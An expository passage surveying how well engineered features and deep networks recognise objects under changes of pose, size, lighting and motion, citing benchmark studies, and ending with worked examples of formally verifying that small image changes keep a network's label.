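Researchers from the same laboratory soon ran a similar test on neural networks. In *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013) rendered objects from seven categories on random backgrounds at three levels of variation. Position, size and pose were fixed at the low level and varied widely at the high level, where objects could appear anywhere in the image.

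They reduced each set of features to its main components, the directions in which the images differed most, and predicted the category from the first few components, then from more and more. Their score is the average accuracy across these predictions, not a percentage of correct answers, so it rewards features that separate the categories in a simple way. Features unrelated to the category should score about 0.5, because accuracy would rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 as components were added.

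| Features | Low variation | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model of V1 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Best of about 500 three-layer networks with random settings | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Network that learned from millions of unlabelled images | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Network that learned from 10 million unlabelled images, then from labelled ones | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Deep convolutional network that learned from about 15 million labelled images | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

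The deep network had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. With little variation, it had no advantage, and the best three-layer network beat it. With high variation, it kept most of its score while every other entry fell close to 0.5.

The network in the third row learned its features from data, yet it scored about the same as the hand-designed model of V1, so learning is not enough by itself. Cadieu and colleagues suggest that this network may have been too shallow, or a poor fit for images of this size. The deep network differed in combining many layers with millions of labelled examples, and the table cannot show how much each contributed.

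*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) focused on high variation. It used 1,960 images in which objects could have any pose and varied in size by a factor of four. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model of V1 scored close to 0. So did a version of HMAX, an older design based on theories of the visual cortex, that used sparse localised features. This family of models had stood out in 2011. Three deep networks did far better, and the best passed 0.5.

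Neither study included SIFT or HOG, so the evidence against them is indirect. In 2011 most engineered features did no better than the model of V1, and in 2013 and 2014 deep networks far outperformed that model. The inference is reasonable because the researchers made the images in much the same way each time, but a single experiment with both kinds of feature would have been stronger evidence. Both studies also left out lighting and occlusion.

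*Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2015) tests eight deep networks, HMAX, raw pixels and 26 people on five categories at seven levels of variation. The people saw each picture for 25 milliseconds. The paper reports results as ordinary percentages, and with five categories, guessing scores 20%.

Raw pixels gave perfect accuracy on a plain background with no variation, but about 30% at the highest level of variation. On natural backgrounds, pixels beat most of the deep networks when nothing varied, then fell to 20% at the highest level, where HMAX scored just above 20%. At that same level, two eight-layer networks did not differ significantly from people, and a 19-layer network did better than people, though brief exposure had made the task hard for them.

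Pixels do well without variation because every car then occupies the same part of the image, so a classifier can learn a rough template of light and dark areas. A test with little variation can therefore rank features in nearly the opposite order from a test with a lot of variation.

### Which changes are hardest

Rotation in depth is the hardest change for both people and deep networks, followed by changes in size, rotation in the image plane and changes in position, according to *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation...* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016). The study used rendered images of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, and held one kind of change fixed at a time to see how much easier recognition became. On natural backgrounds at the highest level of variation, people's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher when objects did not rotate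 in depth. Fixing the position made little difference.

Two deep networks showed the same pattern. With a single kind of change, however, both scored about 100% at every level. Their accuracy fell noticeably only when several changes were combined.

Any such ranking depends on the amounts of change chosen. The hardest level allowed size to vary by 60% and pose by 90° in either direction, and there is no way to tell whether these are equal amounts of change. In 2011, Pinto and colleagues had instead adjusted each kind of change until performance with raw pixels fell by about 10 percentage points, then measured how much performance fell with the other features. For most features, it fell least with changes in position and more with rotation in depth. The two methods agree on this, so it probably does not depend on the chosen ranges.

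The ranking also makes sense physically. Moving an object, or turning it in the image plane, rearranges visible detail. Shrinking it destroys some of that detail, and rotating it in depth replaces some visible surfaces with others. Convolutional networks tolerate changes in position by design, but they have to learn from examples to tolerate changes in pose.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

Entrants in the ImageNet contest trained their programs on about 1.2 million ordinary photographs from 1,000 categories. The programs then labelled 100,000 new photographs. They could offer five labels for each, and an answer counted as correct if any of the five matched.

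*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, reports that a convolutional network from the University of Toronto was wrong on 16.4% of the images, or 15.3% when its builders added further training images. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo system built on engineered features, was wrong on 26.2%. The next three teams had errors of 27.0%, 27.1% and 29.6%, so the runner-up was not an unusually weak example of the older approach. *Detecting avocados to zucchinis* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2013) notes that the network beat the runner-up in nearly every category.

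Progress on engineered systems had also slowed. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, although the organisers changed some categories between years. By 2014 all the top entrants used convolutional networks, and the lowest error rate was 6.7%.

The organisers also examined which objects remained difficult. For each category, they compared the best result of any entry from 2012 to 2014 with the properties of the objects. The share of the image that an object filled was only weakly correlated with how well programs named it (0.14), accounting for about 2% of the variance between categories. The correlation with how well programs located objects was stronger, at about 0.4.

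Texture made a clearer difference. After the organisers adjusted for size, accuracy was 90.5% for untextured objects and 94.6% for those with a little texture. Accuracy in locating an object was 71.4% and 80.2%, respectively. Objects with plain surfaces were therefore still harder to recognise and locate in the years when networks dominated the results. However, the analysis pools the best entries of each year, so it cannot show whether plain surfaces reduced accuracy more or less for networks than for engineered features.

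None of this tests invariance. The correlation with size comes from comparing different objects, such as swimming trunks and spider webs, rather than the same object at different distances. The organisers did not control pose or lighting, and an average over uncontrolled photographs can hide large differences between programs. Suppose that 90% of the photographs of mugs show the handle. A program that recognises 95% of those and only 15% of the rest scores 87% overall. A program that recognises 88% of the first group and 78% of the second also scores 87%, though it is far more tolerant of changes in pose.

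Backgrounds can also raise a contest score. Programs named very large objects, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, with 96.4% accuracy but located them correctly only 73.4% of the time. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that such objects tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which help a program name the object without locating it.

The order of two networks in the contest did not predict their order under controlled variation. OverFeat had an error of 14.2% in the 2013 contest, better than the 2012 winner. But when Kheradpisheh and colleagues tested both networks on rendered objects with plain backgrounds, OverFeat did worse than HMAX, while the 2012 winner did about as well as people. The test may partly explain this result, because OverFeat produced 230,400 features per image and the classifier, with only 1,500 training images, may have fit accidental patterns.

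### Matching the same point in two photographs

Matching, a narrower task than recognition, means finding the point in one photograph that shows the same physical spot as a given point in another. Engineers use matches to track motion, work out the 3-D structure of a scene, and identify particular objects.

As Lowe describes it, SIFT compares each feature description in a new image with a stored collection and takes the closest match. Many of these matches are wrong, because most points in a cluttered background have no correct match in the collection. SIFT then looks for groups of at least three matches that agree on the object's position, size and orientation, and checks each group against a geometric model. If a wrong match had a 1% chance of agreeing with a given position and orientation, two independent wrong matches would both agree by accident only once in 10,000 cases. SIFT can therefore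 tolerate many wrong matches.

Lowe tested the features on 32 photographs, which included outdoor scenes, faces, industrial objects and aerial views. He used a computer to rotate, shrink and stretch them, change their brightness and contrast, and add noise. Because he knew what changes had been made, he could calculate exactly where each point should reappear. The type of photograph had almost no influence on the results. This is an advantage of features that do not depend on training images, because there is no training set for new photographs to differ from.

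The test also favoured SIFT, because it changed only flat pictures as a whole, and SIFT is designed to cancel most of those changes. No solid object turned to reveal a new side, and no shadow moved across a surface. The experiment also didn't compare SIFT with a learned method.

Designing features to tolerate more distortion can make them less reliable. Some researchers built features that also compensate for the way a flat surface stretches and narrows when it tilts. Lowe cites measurements by Krystian Mikolajczyk in which a program re-detected these features less reliably than SIFT's unless the surface had tilted by more than about 40°. The extra adjustment made them more sensitive to noise.

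Engineered features should hold up better at matching than at naming categories. In matching, the two photographs show the same surface, and simple geometry describes much of the difference between them. No formula describes the difference between a sports car and a van, so a program that labels both as "car" needs information about what cars have in common, which has to come from examples or from a person.

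### Training data, computing power and tuning

The networks in these comparisons differed from the other models in prior training as well as in how they obtained their features. In the tests by Cadieu and colleagues, the 2012 network had been trained on about 15 million labelled photographs, while the model of V1 had no training before its classifier was fitted. Some of the network's tolerance may come from training on images of cars and animals in many poses. Kheradpisheh and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their study.

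The ImageNet contest is less open to this objection, because the 16.4% and 26.2% results came from the same training images. The Toronto team used extra images in its other entry, but they lowered its error by only 1.1 points. More labelled data would probably not have made the engineered features competitive. When Pinto and colleagues tripled their training sets in 2011, the ranking of the features hardly changed. The benefit of more data also depends partly on the method, because a network can use extra examples to improve its features, while a system with fixed features can improve only its classifier.

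The effect of computing power is harder to isolate because none of these studies gave both kinds of system the same amount of computing. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the rise of networks to large training sets, efficient programs and graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once.

Tuning may have favoured either side. Pinto and colleagues used settings that reproduced good scores on Caltech101, and other settings might have suited rendered objects better. But the 2013 search through about 500 three-layer networks suggests that tuning has limits, because it produced the best score of all at low variation but only 0.53 at high variation. In the ImageNet contest, each team tuned its own system and had good reason to do it well.

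The contest's organisers separated the effect of more data from that of a new method in one case, though not for the 2012 result. A University of Amsterdam team's 2013 system for locating objects scored 22.6% on the contest's measure. Trained on the larger 2014 set with no other change, it scored 26.3%, a gain of 3.7 points. The team's new method scored 32.0% on the same data, a further gain of 5.7 points.

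## Tests of learned recognisers under changed pose, light, scale and motion

In the comparisons with engineered features, researchers usually fitted the final classifier to images that varied as much as the test images did. Because recognisers in use encounter conditions that nobody prepared them for, several groups from about 2017 tested networks on poses, distortions and cameras that were rare or missing in the training data. Networks have since improved a great deal on some of these tests, so scores from before 2025 don't show how well current recognisers perform.

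### Pose

A learned recogniser has trouble with rotation in depth when its training photographs rarely show the surfaces that the rotation exposes. Most photographs of buses show them upright, so a network has few pictures of overturned buses to learn from.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used a graphics program to search for such failures. They placed detailed 3-D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, at random positions, distances and rotations against a plain background. For the median object, the widely used network Inception-v3 gave the right name in only 3.09% of the images. Poor rendering does not explain this, because the network was right 83% of the time when the objects were upright and at ordinary distances, compared with 77% on ImageNet photographs.

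Random sampling gives an upside-down bus as much weight as an upright one and places some objects so far from the camera that they appear tiny, so the 3.09% figure does not represent performance in ordinary use. The experiment also had no human comparison, although a person could easily recognise many of the misnamed images.

Alcorn and colleagues took images that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified and tested them on two other networks trained on ImageNet, which misclassified over 99% of them. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of photographs, misclassified 75.5%. These shared failures could be due to a shortage of unusual poses in both collections or to a weakness common to all networks of the time.

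The obvious repair is to add unusual poses to the training images. Doing this with AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, cut its error on random poses of the 30 training objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories, the error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned how 30 particular objects look from odd angles, and little of this carried over to a different bus or taxi. Training on thousands of objects might have worked better.

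*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) instead used real photographs, which paid workers took of household objects in their own homes. A phone displayed a box with labelled faces, and the worker turned the object to match it. The researchers chose at random among 50 rotations, three camera angles and four kinds of room. The collection has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, networks published between 2012 and 2018 showed a 40–45% drop in performance from ImageNet. Pose accounts for only part of the drop, because the camera angle and background also changed.

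*DINOv3* (2025), a report on a vision transformer of the same name, gives more recent scores. The researchers left each network's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using ImageNet photographs. The table's last column is an error score on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially distorted photographs, so lower is better.

| Network | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
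|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | images with text | 89.3% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | images with text | 89.1% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | images with text | 87.9% | 71.9% | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 87.3% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 88.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |

The accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet had shrunk to about nine points for the best networks, but the best one still misnamed one ObjectNet photograph in five. The comparison is approximate because a classifier trained on ImageNet can be tested on ObjectNet only with the object categories that both collections contain, although Barbu and colleagues found these only slightly harder than the average ImageNet category.

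*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested recognition of 51 objects, upright and rotated, with the backgrounds removed to isolate the effect of rotation. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would score 50%. People and models both did well on upright objects. On rotated ones, people with unlimited time scored 98.9%, while five leading vision networks averaged 67.1%. Vision-language models from 2024 ranged from 45.8% for Claude 3 Opus to 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with GPT-4o at 84.8%.

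The choice of images exaggerated the networks' weakness. Another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified almost half of the rotated pictures, and for those pictures the wrong option was EfficientNet's answer. The five networks averaged 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the rest. In earlier work, EfficientNet had failed on only about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups in that proportion would raise the networks' average to roughly 76%, which is still far below people's.

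People did no better than the networks when they had little time to process the picture. They scored 69.8% on rotated objects after seeing a picture for 40 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cut short their processing. With 150 milliseconds they scored 88.4%. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that recognising an unusual pose takes extra mental steps. The vision networks they tested perform a fixed number of steps on every image, so more time would not improve the networks' scores.

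*Object Recognition Under Multifarious Conditions* (Temel, Lee and AlRegib, 2019) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial recognition services on photographs of 23 objects. Both were most accurate on front views and least accurate on overhead views, which hide many of an object's distinctive parts. Accuracy was also higher against a plain white background than in a real office or living room. The choice of camera affected accuracy less than viewpoint or background did.

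### Judging how far something has turned

Much of the recent work on rotation tests whether a vision-language model can work out how an object has been rotated, rather than whether it can name the object.

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) rotated whole photographs counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked models to pick the angle, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy on a set of 50 photographs.

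| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

GPT-5 averages exactly 50% on the two quarter turns, and the other two models come close. A model that always noticed when a picture was on its side, but guessed which side, would also average 50%. When Niu and colleagues gave a smaller model extra training on 1,000 other photographs, its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but every gain at 90° came with a loss at 270°, and vice versa.

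After training had failed, the researchers found a workaround. They made four copies of each picture, rotated them by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and asked GPT-4o how far each was rotated. They then subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took the majority result. Whatever the original angle, one copy is upright and another is upside down, and the model usually gets those two right. The method raised accuracy from 65% to 88% at 90° and from 21% to 86% at 270°, but it takes four times as much computation.

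*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested rotation in depth, using photographs of 73 products, each taken at 5° steps on a turntable. The researchers showed 12 models two views of the same product. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, was right 97.9% of the time about whether the product had turned, but 53.1% of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large. People were right 88.9% of the time on the second task, and guessing would give 33.3%. When three open models had to choose an exact angle, at least 91.8% of each model's answers were 0°, 90° or 180°, and this hardly changed when the researchers removed the pictures.

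A recogniser with perfect invariance to pose could discard the angle of rotation and still give the right name every time, so these results do not mean that the models misname rotated objects. The three open models, however, had kept information about the angle and were failing to use it. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the numbers inside each model, and it recovered the rough size of the turn more accurately than the model's own answers did. When they passed such estimates back to the models as text, average accuracy rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

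*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) describes a related weakness in models asked to predict how a picture would look after a half turn. Their mistakes did not come simply from failing to recognise rotated images. Such skills matter for a robot that has to grasp a mug by its handle, since identifying the object as a mug does not locate the handle.

### Position and size

In principle, the sliding grids of a convolutional network make it tolerant of changes in position. If an object moves one pixel to the right, the responses also move one pixel to the right and are otherwise unchanged. Most networks break this pattern by subsampling, which means they save computing by passing only some of the responses, such as every second one, to the next layer.

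To illustrate the problem, suppose that a row of eight pixels is black except for one pixel, part of a thin line, with a brightness of 4. A filter doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours, and the network then replaces negative results with zero. The result is 2 × 4 = 8 at the line and 0 everywhere else. The next layer receives only the first, third, fifth and seventh values.

| | All eight responses | Values passed on |
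|---|---|---|
| Line at pixel 3 | 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 8 0 0 |
| Line at pixel 4 | 0 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Line at pixel 3, smoothed first | 0 2 4 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 4 0 0 |
| Line at pixel 4, smoothed first | 0 0 2 4 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 0 |

Without smoothing, a shift of one pixel makes the line vanish. Smoothing replaces each response with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The values passed on then add up to 4 in both positions, but smoothing also removes some fine detail.

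Pooling here would keep the larger value in each pair of neighbours. This would preserve the response to a thin line, but the output for a wider line would still depend on its position. Two neighbouring responses of 8 produce one 8 if they fall in the same pair and two 8s if they fall in different pairs.

The effect builds up over several layers. If a network halves its grid five times, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to leave the final pattern intact, apart from effects at the image's edges. A vision transformer has a similar problem because it divides the image into fixed patches. DINOv3's patches are 16 pixels wide, so a three-pixel shift changes the contents of nearly every patch. Both kinds of network can learn from examples to tolerate shifts, but their design does not guarantee it.

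Convolution helps even less with changes in size. A filter that matches a button 10 pixels wide does not match the same button at 20 pixels, whereas SIFT estimates the size and corrects for it. A network has to learn what objects look like at each size or process several resized copies of the image.

In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues took objects in random poses that Inception-v3 had named correctly and changed one thing at a time. Typically, the smallest change that produced a wrong name was a sideways shift of 2 pixels, a rotation of 8° to 10°, or a 5.4% change in the area of the box around the object, which is about 2.7% in width and height. They also cite studies from the same period, including those by Azulay and Weiss and by Engstrom and colleagues, that found networks sensitive to shifts of a flat image.

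Small changes in pose probably cause fewer errors in ordinary photographs than in the test that started from random poses. Inception-v3 was right in so few random poses that many of the starting points must have been close to a pose it got wrong. When Ollikka and colleagues turned objects only 10° from their usual pose, five later networks scored between 91% and 100%, although they had only two names to choose from.

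Training a network on images of several sizes changes which sizes it handles well. The DINOv3 team trained its network mainly on images 256 pixels across, then added a short phase with a mixture of sizes up to 768 pixels. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose for large images and fell slightly for small ones. The network's internal features also appeared stable on images more than 4,000 pixels across. This test enlarged whole photographs, so it is more like using a higher-resolution camera than moving closer to an object.

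### Lighting and image quality

Many networks rely heavily on texture, such as fur or wood grain. Noise, blur and heavy compression damage texture even when they leave an object's outline visible, so a network can fail on a picture that a person recognises easily.

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, became the standard test of this weakness. It consists of ImageNet test photographs with computer-generated noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults, each at several strengths. Networks of that period had learned from clean photographs, so a good score meant they could handle distortions they had not seen in training.

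Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good score on ImageNet-C may now reflect training on the same distortions that the test uses. Many recent networks learn from huge collections of web images, such as LAION, which already contain noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. The researchers easily found examples in LAION by searching for the names of the distortions.

They built a replacement using six distortions that should be very rare even on the web. It has more than 130,000 images in 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, they further trained a large web-trained network on images with the same distortions.

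| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | breaks it into bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | displaces strips of the image and its colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |
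| Geometric shapes | covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | pastes pieces of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The table suggests that having already seen the test conditions explains only part of the network's success. Training on such images raised its average accuracy from 57% to 88%, and some of the improvement on ImageNet-C since 2019 probably comes from similar training. But the network reached 57%, which is far above guessing, with little or no training on such images.

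The comparison with people is stronger evidence against the objection. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision networks and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best network was about as accurate as the best person on images distorted by mosaics, glitches or vertical lines, although people did better on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best network was far more accurate. Networks and people often failed on different images, so similar scores do not mean they recognise objects in the same way.

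Both tests alter a finished photograph rather than the lighting of the scene. Moving a real lamp changes shading and shadows in ways that depend on an object's shape. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects at three levels of light, and accuracy typically varied by no more than 2.29 points. But overall accuracy was only about 3%, so it had little room to fall. The evidence about real lighting is therefore much weaker than the evidence about noise and blur.

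### Motion

Movement can blur a single frame, and it can also make a recogniser's label change from one frame to the next. The training data for web-trained networks includes blurred images. Label changes are harder to prevent, because a moving object shifts, turns and changes size slightly in every frame, and any of these changes may alter the label.

An ordinary accuracy score does not reveal this problem. A recogniser that is right on 95% of frames will get ten frames in a row right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) if its errors are independent, but close to 95% of the time if they are bunched together in a few difficult clips. A stricter test gives credit only when every frame in a short run is right. Combining answers from several frames removes scattered errors, much as B-Human's robots ignored false balls by waiting for several sightings, but it does not help when the recogniser misnames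 an object for a whole clip.

Tracking provides some recent evidence on how stable networks are over time. In the DINOv3 paper's tests, a program started with the outlines of objects in a video's first frame. It followed the objects by searching each new frame for patches whose features resembled those of patches it had already labelled. The networks had no extra training on video. DINOv3 scored 83.3 out of 100 on one standard collection of videos, 80.7 on a second and 55.6 on a third, called MOSE, so it still lost or confused many objects.

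Perception Encoder had the best ObjectNet score in the earlier table, but it scored only 49.8 on the first collection. It also did worse than DINOv3 at matching points between different views of the same object, with 39.9% against 64.4%. The network that is best at naming objects in photographs may therefore not be the most stable on video. However, tracking a marked object is a different task from naming it, so these scores do not show how often labels change between frames.

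### Objects in front of a robot

Most of these tests use web photographs or rendered images. Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017), in *Are we done with object recognition?*, used the cameras of iCub, a humanoid robot. A person held up 200 household objects, ten from each of 20 categories. They rotated each one in the plane of the image, rotated it in depth, moved it nearer and farther, carried it past different backgrounds, and finally moved it freely, as if showing it to a child.

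The accuracy of four networks trained on ImageNet was roughly 50–60% lower on these images than on ImageNet photographs of the same 11 categories. The researchers then kept the networks' features and fitted a new classifier to nine objects from each category, leaving the tenth for testing. Accuracy rose to between about 70% and 90%, which shows that the features were useful for the robot's images but the original classifiers did not suit them.

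The new classifiers performed well only on the kinds of movement they had been trained on. One trained on objects moving nearer and farther, for example, did poorly on objects turning in depth. The researchers used images from a single day for the test, so this was not an effect of lighting. Pasquale and colleagues were surprised that even for simple changes, such as size and rotation in the image plane, training on one did not prepare a classifier for another. Training on the freely moving objects worked well for every kind of movement, so someone teaching such a robot can handle objects naturally instead of recording each movement separately.

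More pictures of the same objects hardly helped the robot to recognise a new mug as a mug. Increasing the number of different training objects from one to seven per category, with the number of pictures held constant, raised accuracy by more than 20 points. But when the robot had to tell individual objects apart, such as one book from another, more pictures of each object raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. An engineer should therefore collect pictures of more objects if the robot needs to recognise categories, and more pictures of each object if it needs to identify individual ones.

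These results are for networks from 2012 to 2016, and current ones would probably lose less accuracy on the same images. Pasquale and colleagues found that adding objects and images had similar effects in another robotics dataset, filmed on a turntable, so the pattern is not unique to iCub.

### What made networks more robust

Augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images, is the easiest way to increase variety, but it is limited to changes that software can make to a photograph. Simple editing can turn a photograph of a mug upside down, but it can't reveal the side of the mug that the camera never saw. Ollikka and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on rotated pictures recognised objects well when they were rotated in the image plane but still failed when they were rotated in depth.

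More images and larger networks have not been enough by themselves to make recognisers robust. Ollikka and colleagues tested several networks, including SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion images, yet its accuracy fell from 100% on upright objects to 70.1% on rotated ones. DINOv3, with 7 billion weights, did better than EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion, on ImageNet, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C.

Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, which learned from text along with images, are among the best networks on ObjectNet, so learning from text may help, but it isn't necessary for a high score. DINOv3 learned its features from images alone and came within 1.2 points of Perception Encoder on ObjectNet, with fewer errors on ImageNet-C. It also scored 12.6 points higher on ObjectNet than its predecessor, DINOv2. The two DINO models differ in both size and training method, so the comparison can't show which change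 was responsible.

The objection about practice applies to ObjectNet as well. Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border around every published image, so that anyone can check whether a training collection includes it, and they forbade people to train on the images. When they trained networks on the images themselves, scores rose only a little. The border and the ban guard against networks that have memorised the test, but not against those that have learned from other photographs of chairs lying on their sides. Such practice is an advantage for an engineer who expects to meet overturned chairs. It becomes a problem only when someone treats the score as evidence about conditions absent from both the test and the training data.

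## What proofs and statistical tests can establish

The tests described so far cover only the images that researchers tried. A mathematical proof can cover every image in a set far too large to test, and a statistical test can put an upper limit on the error rate for untried images. But a proof needs a specification, and a statistical test needs images that represent the conditions of use. Both requirements are hard to meet for object recognition.

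### The specification problem

A pedestrian detector should report a pedestrian exactly when the image shows one. But a program receives the image as an array of numbers, and nobody can write down a rule for which arrays show a pedestrian, since that rule would itself be a perfect recogniser.

Some networks do not have this problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 networks, called ACAS Xu, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers could write ten exact requirements in terms of those numbers. Requirements for recognizing objects cannot be written in terms of pixels in the same way.

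The orange-ball detector has the same problem. A piece of fruit on the pitch could pass its tests for colour, roundness and size, so proving that the code applies those tests correctly does not prove that the detector finds balls.

Some useful proofs about rules are very short, while similar proofs about networks take much more work. Suppose the detector finds a ball whose pixels all have a brightness of 240. Uniform dimming multiplies every pixel's brightness by the same factor and leaves hue and saturation unchanged, so the ball's pixels keep passing the colour test until the factor drops below 100/240, or about 42%. Dimming cannot turn any other pixel orange, so the patch keeps its shape and size, and the detector still finds the ball. Apart from rounding, this argument covers every such photograph.

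### Code review and coverage

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by its branch coverage, the share of its decision outcomes that at least one test has triggered. Four images are enough for full branch coverage of the ball detector: one that fails on colour, one that fails on roundness, one that fails on size, and one that passes. These could expose a reversed comparison or a crash, but not the failure in half-shadow, because the code has no branch for that case. A person reviewing the code might notice the gap, but only if they thought of shadows.

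Branch coverage is useless for most networks, since they carry out the same multiplications and additions on every image. Some researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that respond above some threshold to at least one test image. They hoped that unusual images would activate units that ordinary ones don't, and that this would expose errors, as running untested code exposes bugs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) mentions two tools built on this idea. DeepXplore alters images until similar driving networks disagree about them, while trying to raise neuron coverage. DeepTest transforms images and checks whether a driving network still behaves consistently.

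The comparison with code is weak because a unit in a network rarely has a separate function, and its effect depends on how other units respond. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, yet a single image that switches them all on gives 100% neuron coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They found that when images were generated to raise coverage, they exposed fewer defects and looked less natural. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a network has few errors left.

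### Proving that small changes keep the label

Most proofs about image networks avoid the specification problem by starting from one photograph that a person has labelled. The property to prove is that changing each pixel value by at most ε (epsilon) never changes the network's label. In symbols, f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x within that limit, where x₀ is the photograph and f(x) is the network's label for x.

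Even a tiny ε covers an enormous number of images. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, possible images. No test could check them all, although they would all look the same to a person.

Exact checking is hard because a program may have to consider two cases for every ReLU, a common kind of unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The arithmetic is simple in either case, but each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their method reduced the work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it had to.

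One set of test problems in the competition consists of small ReLU networks built from random logic formulas. Each network can produce a certain output only if some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies the formula. A program that could check every network quickly could therefore solve every such formula quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

### Bounds by hand

Verification programs usually avoid most of the cases by calculating bounds, which are limits that each unit's output cannot exceed. Consider an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both with a brightness of 5, and this network:

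- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- score = h₁ − 3h₂ − 3, where a positive score means "ball"

The original image scores 10 − 0 − 3 = 7. With ε = 1, each pixel can take any value from 4 to 6. The simplest method carries these intervals through the network.

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 8 and 12, and so does h₁.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. The score is therefore at least 8 − 3 × 2 − 3 = −1 and at most 12 − 0 − 3 = 9.

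Since the lower bound is negative, the method can't rule out a change of label. But no permitted image scores −1, because h₁ is 8 only when x₁ is 4, and h₂ is 2 only when x₁ is 6. The method bounds h₁ and h₂ as if they were independent, even though both depend on the same pixels. In a deep network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

A better method writes the bound on the score in terms of the pixels. It replaces each uncertain ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For inputs z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Substituting this bound for h₂ shows that the score is at least −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 6. This expression is smallest at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4, where it equals 1, so the label can't change.

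If the straight lines are still too loose, the program splits a unit into its two cases, off and on, and bounds the score separately in each. Here, the score is at least 5 when h₂ is off and at least 1 when it is on. Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, eventually gives an exact answer, but each split can double the work.

With ε = 2, the property is false, because the image with x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3 scores 10 − 12 − 3 = −5. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network.

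### What current verification programs can settle

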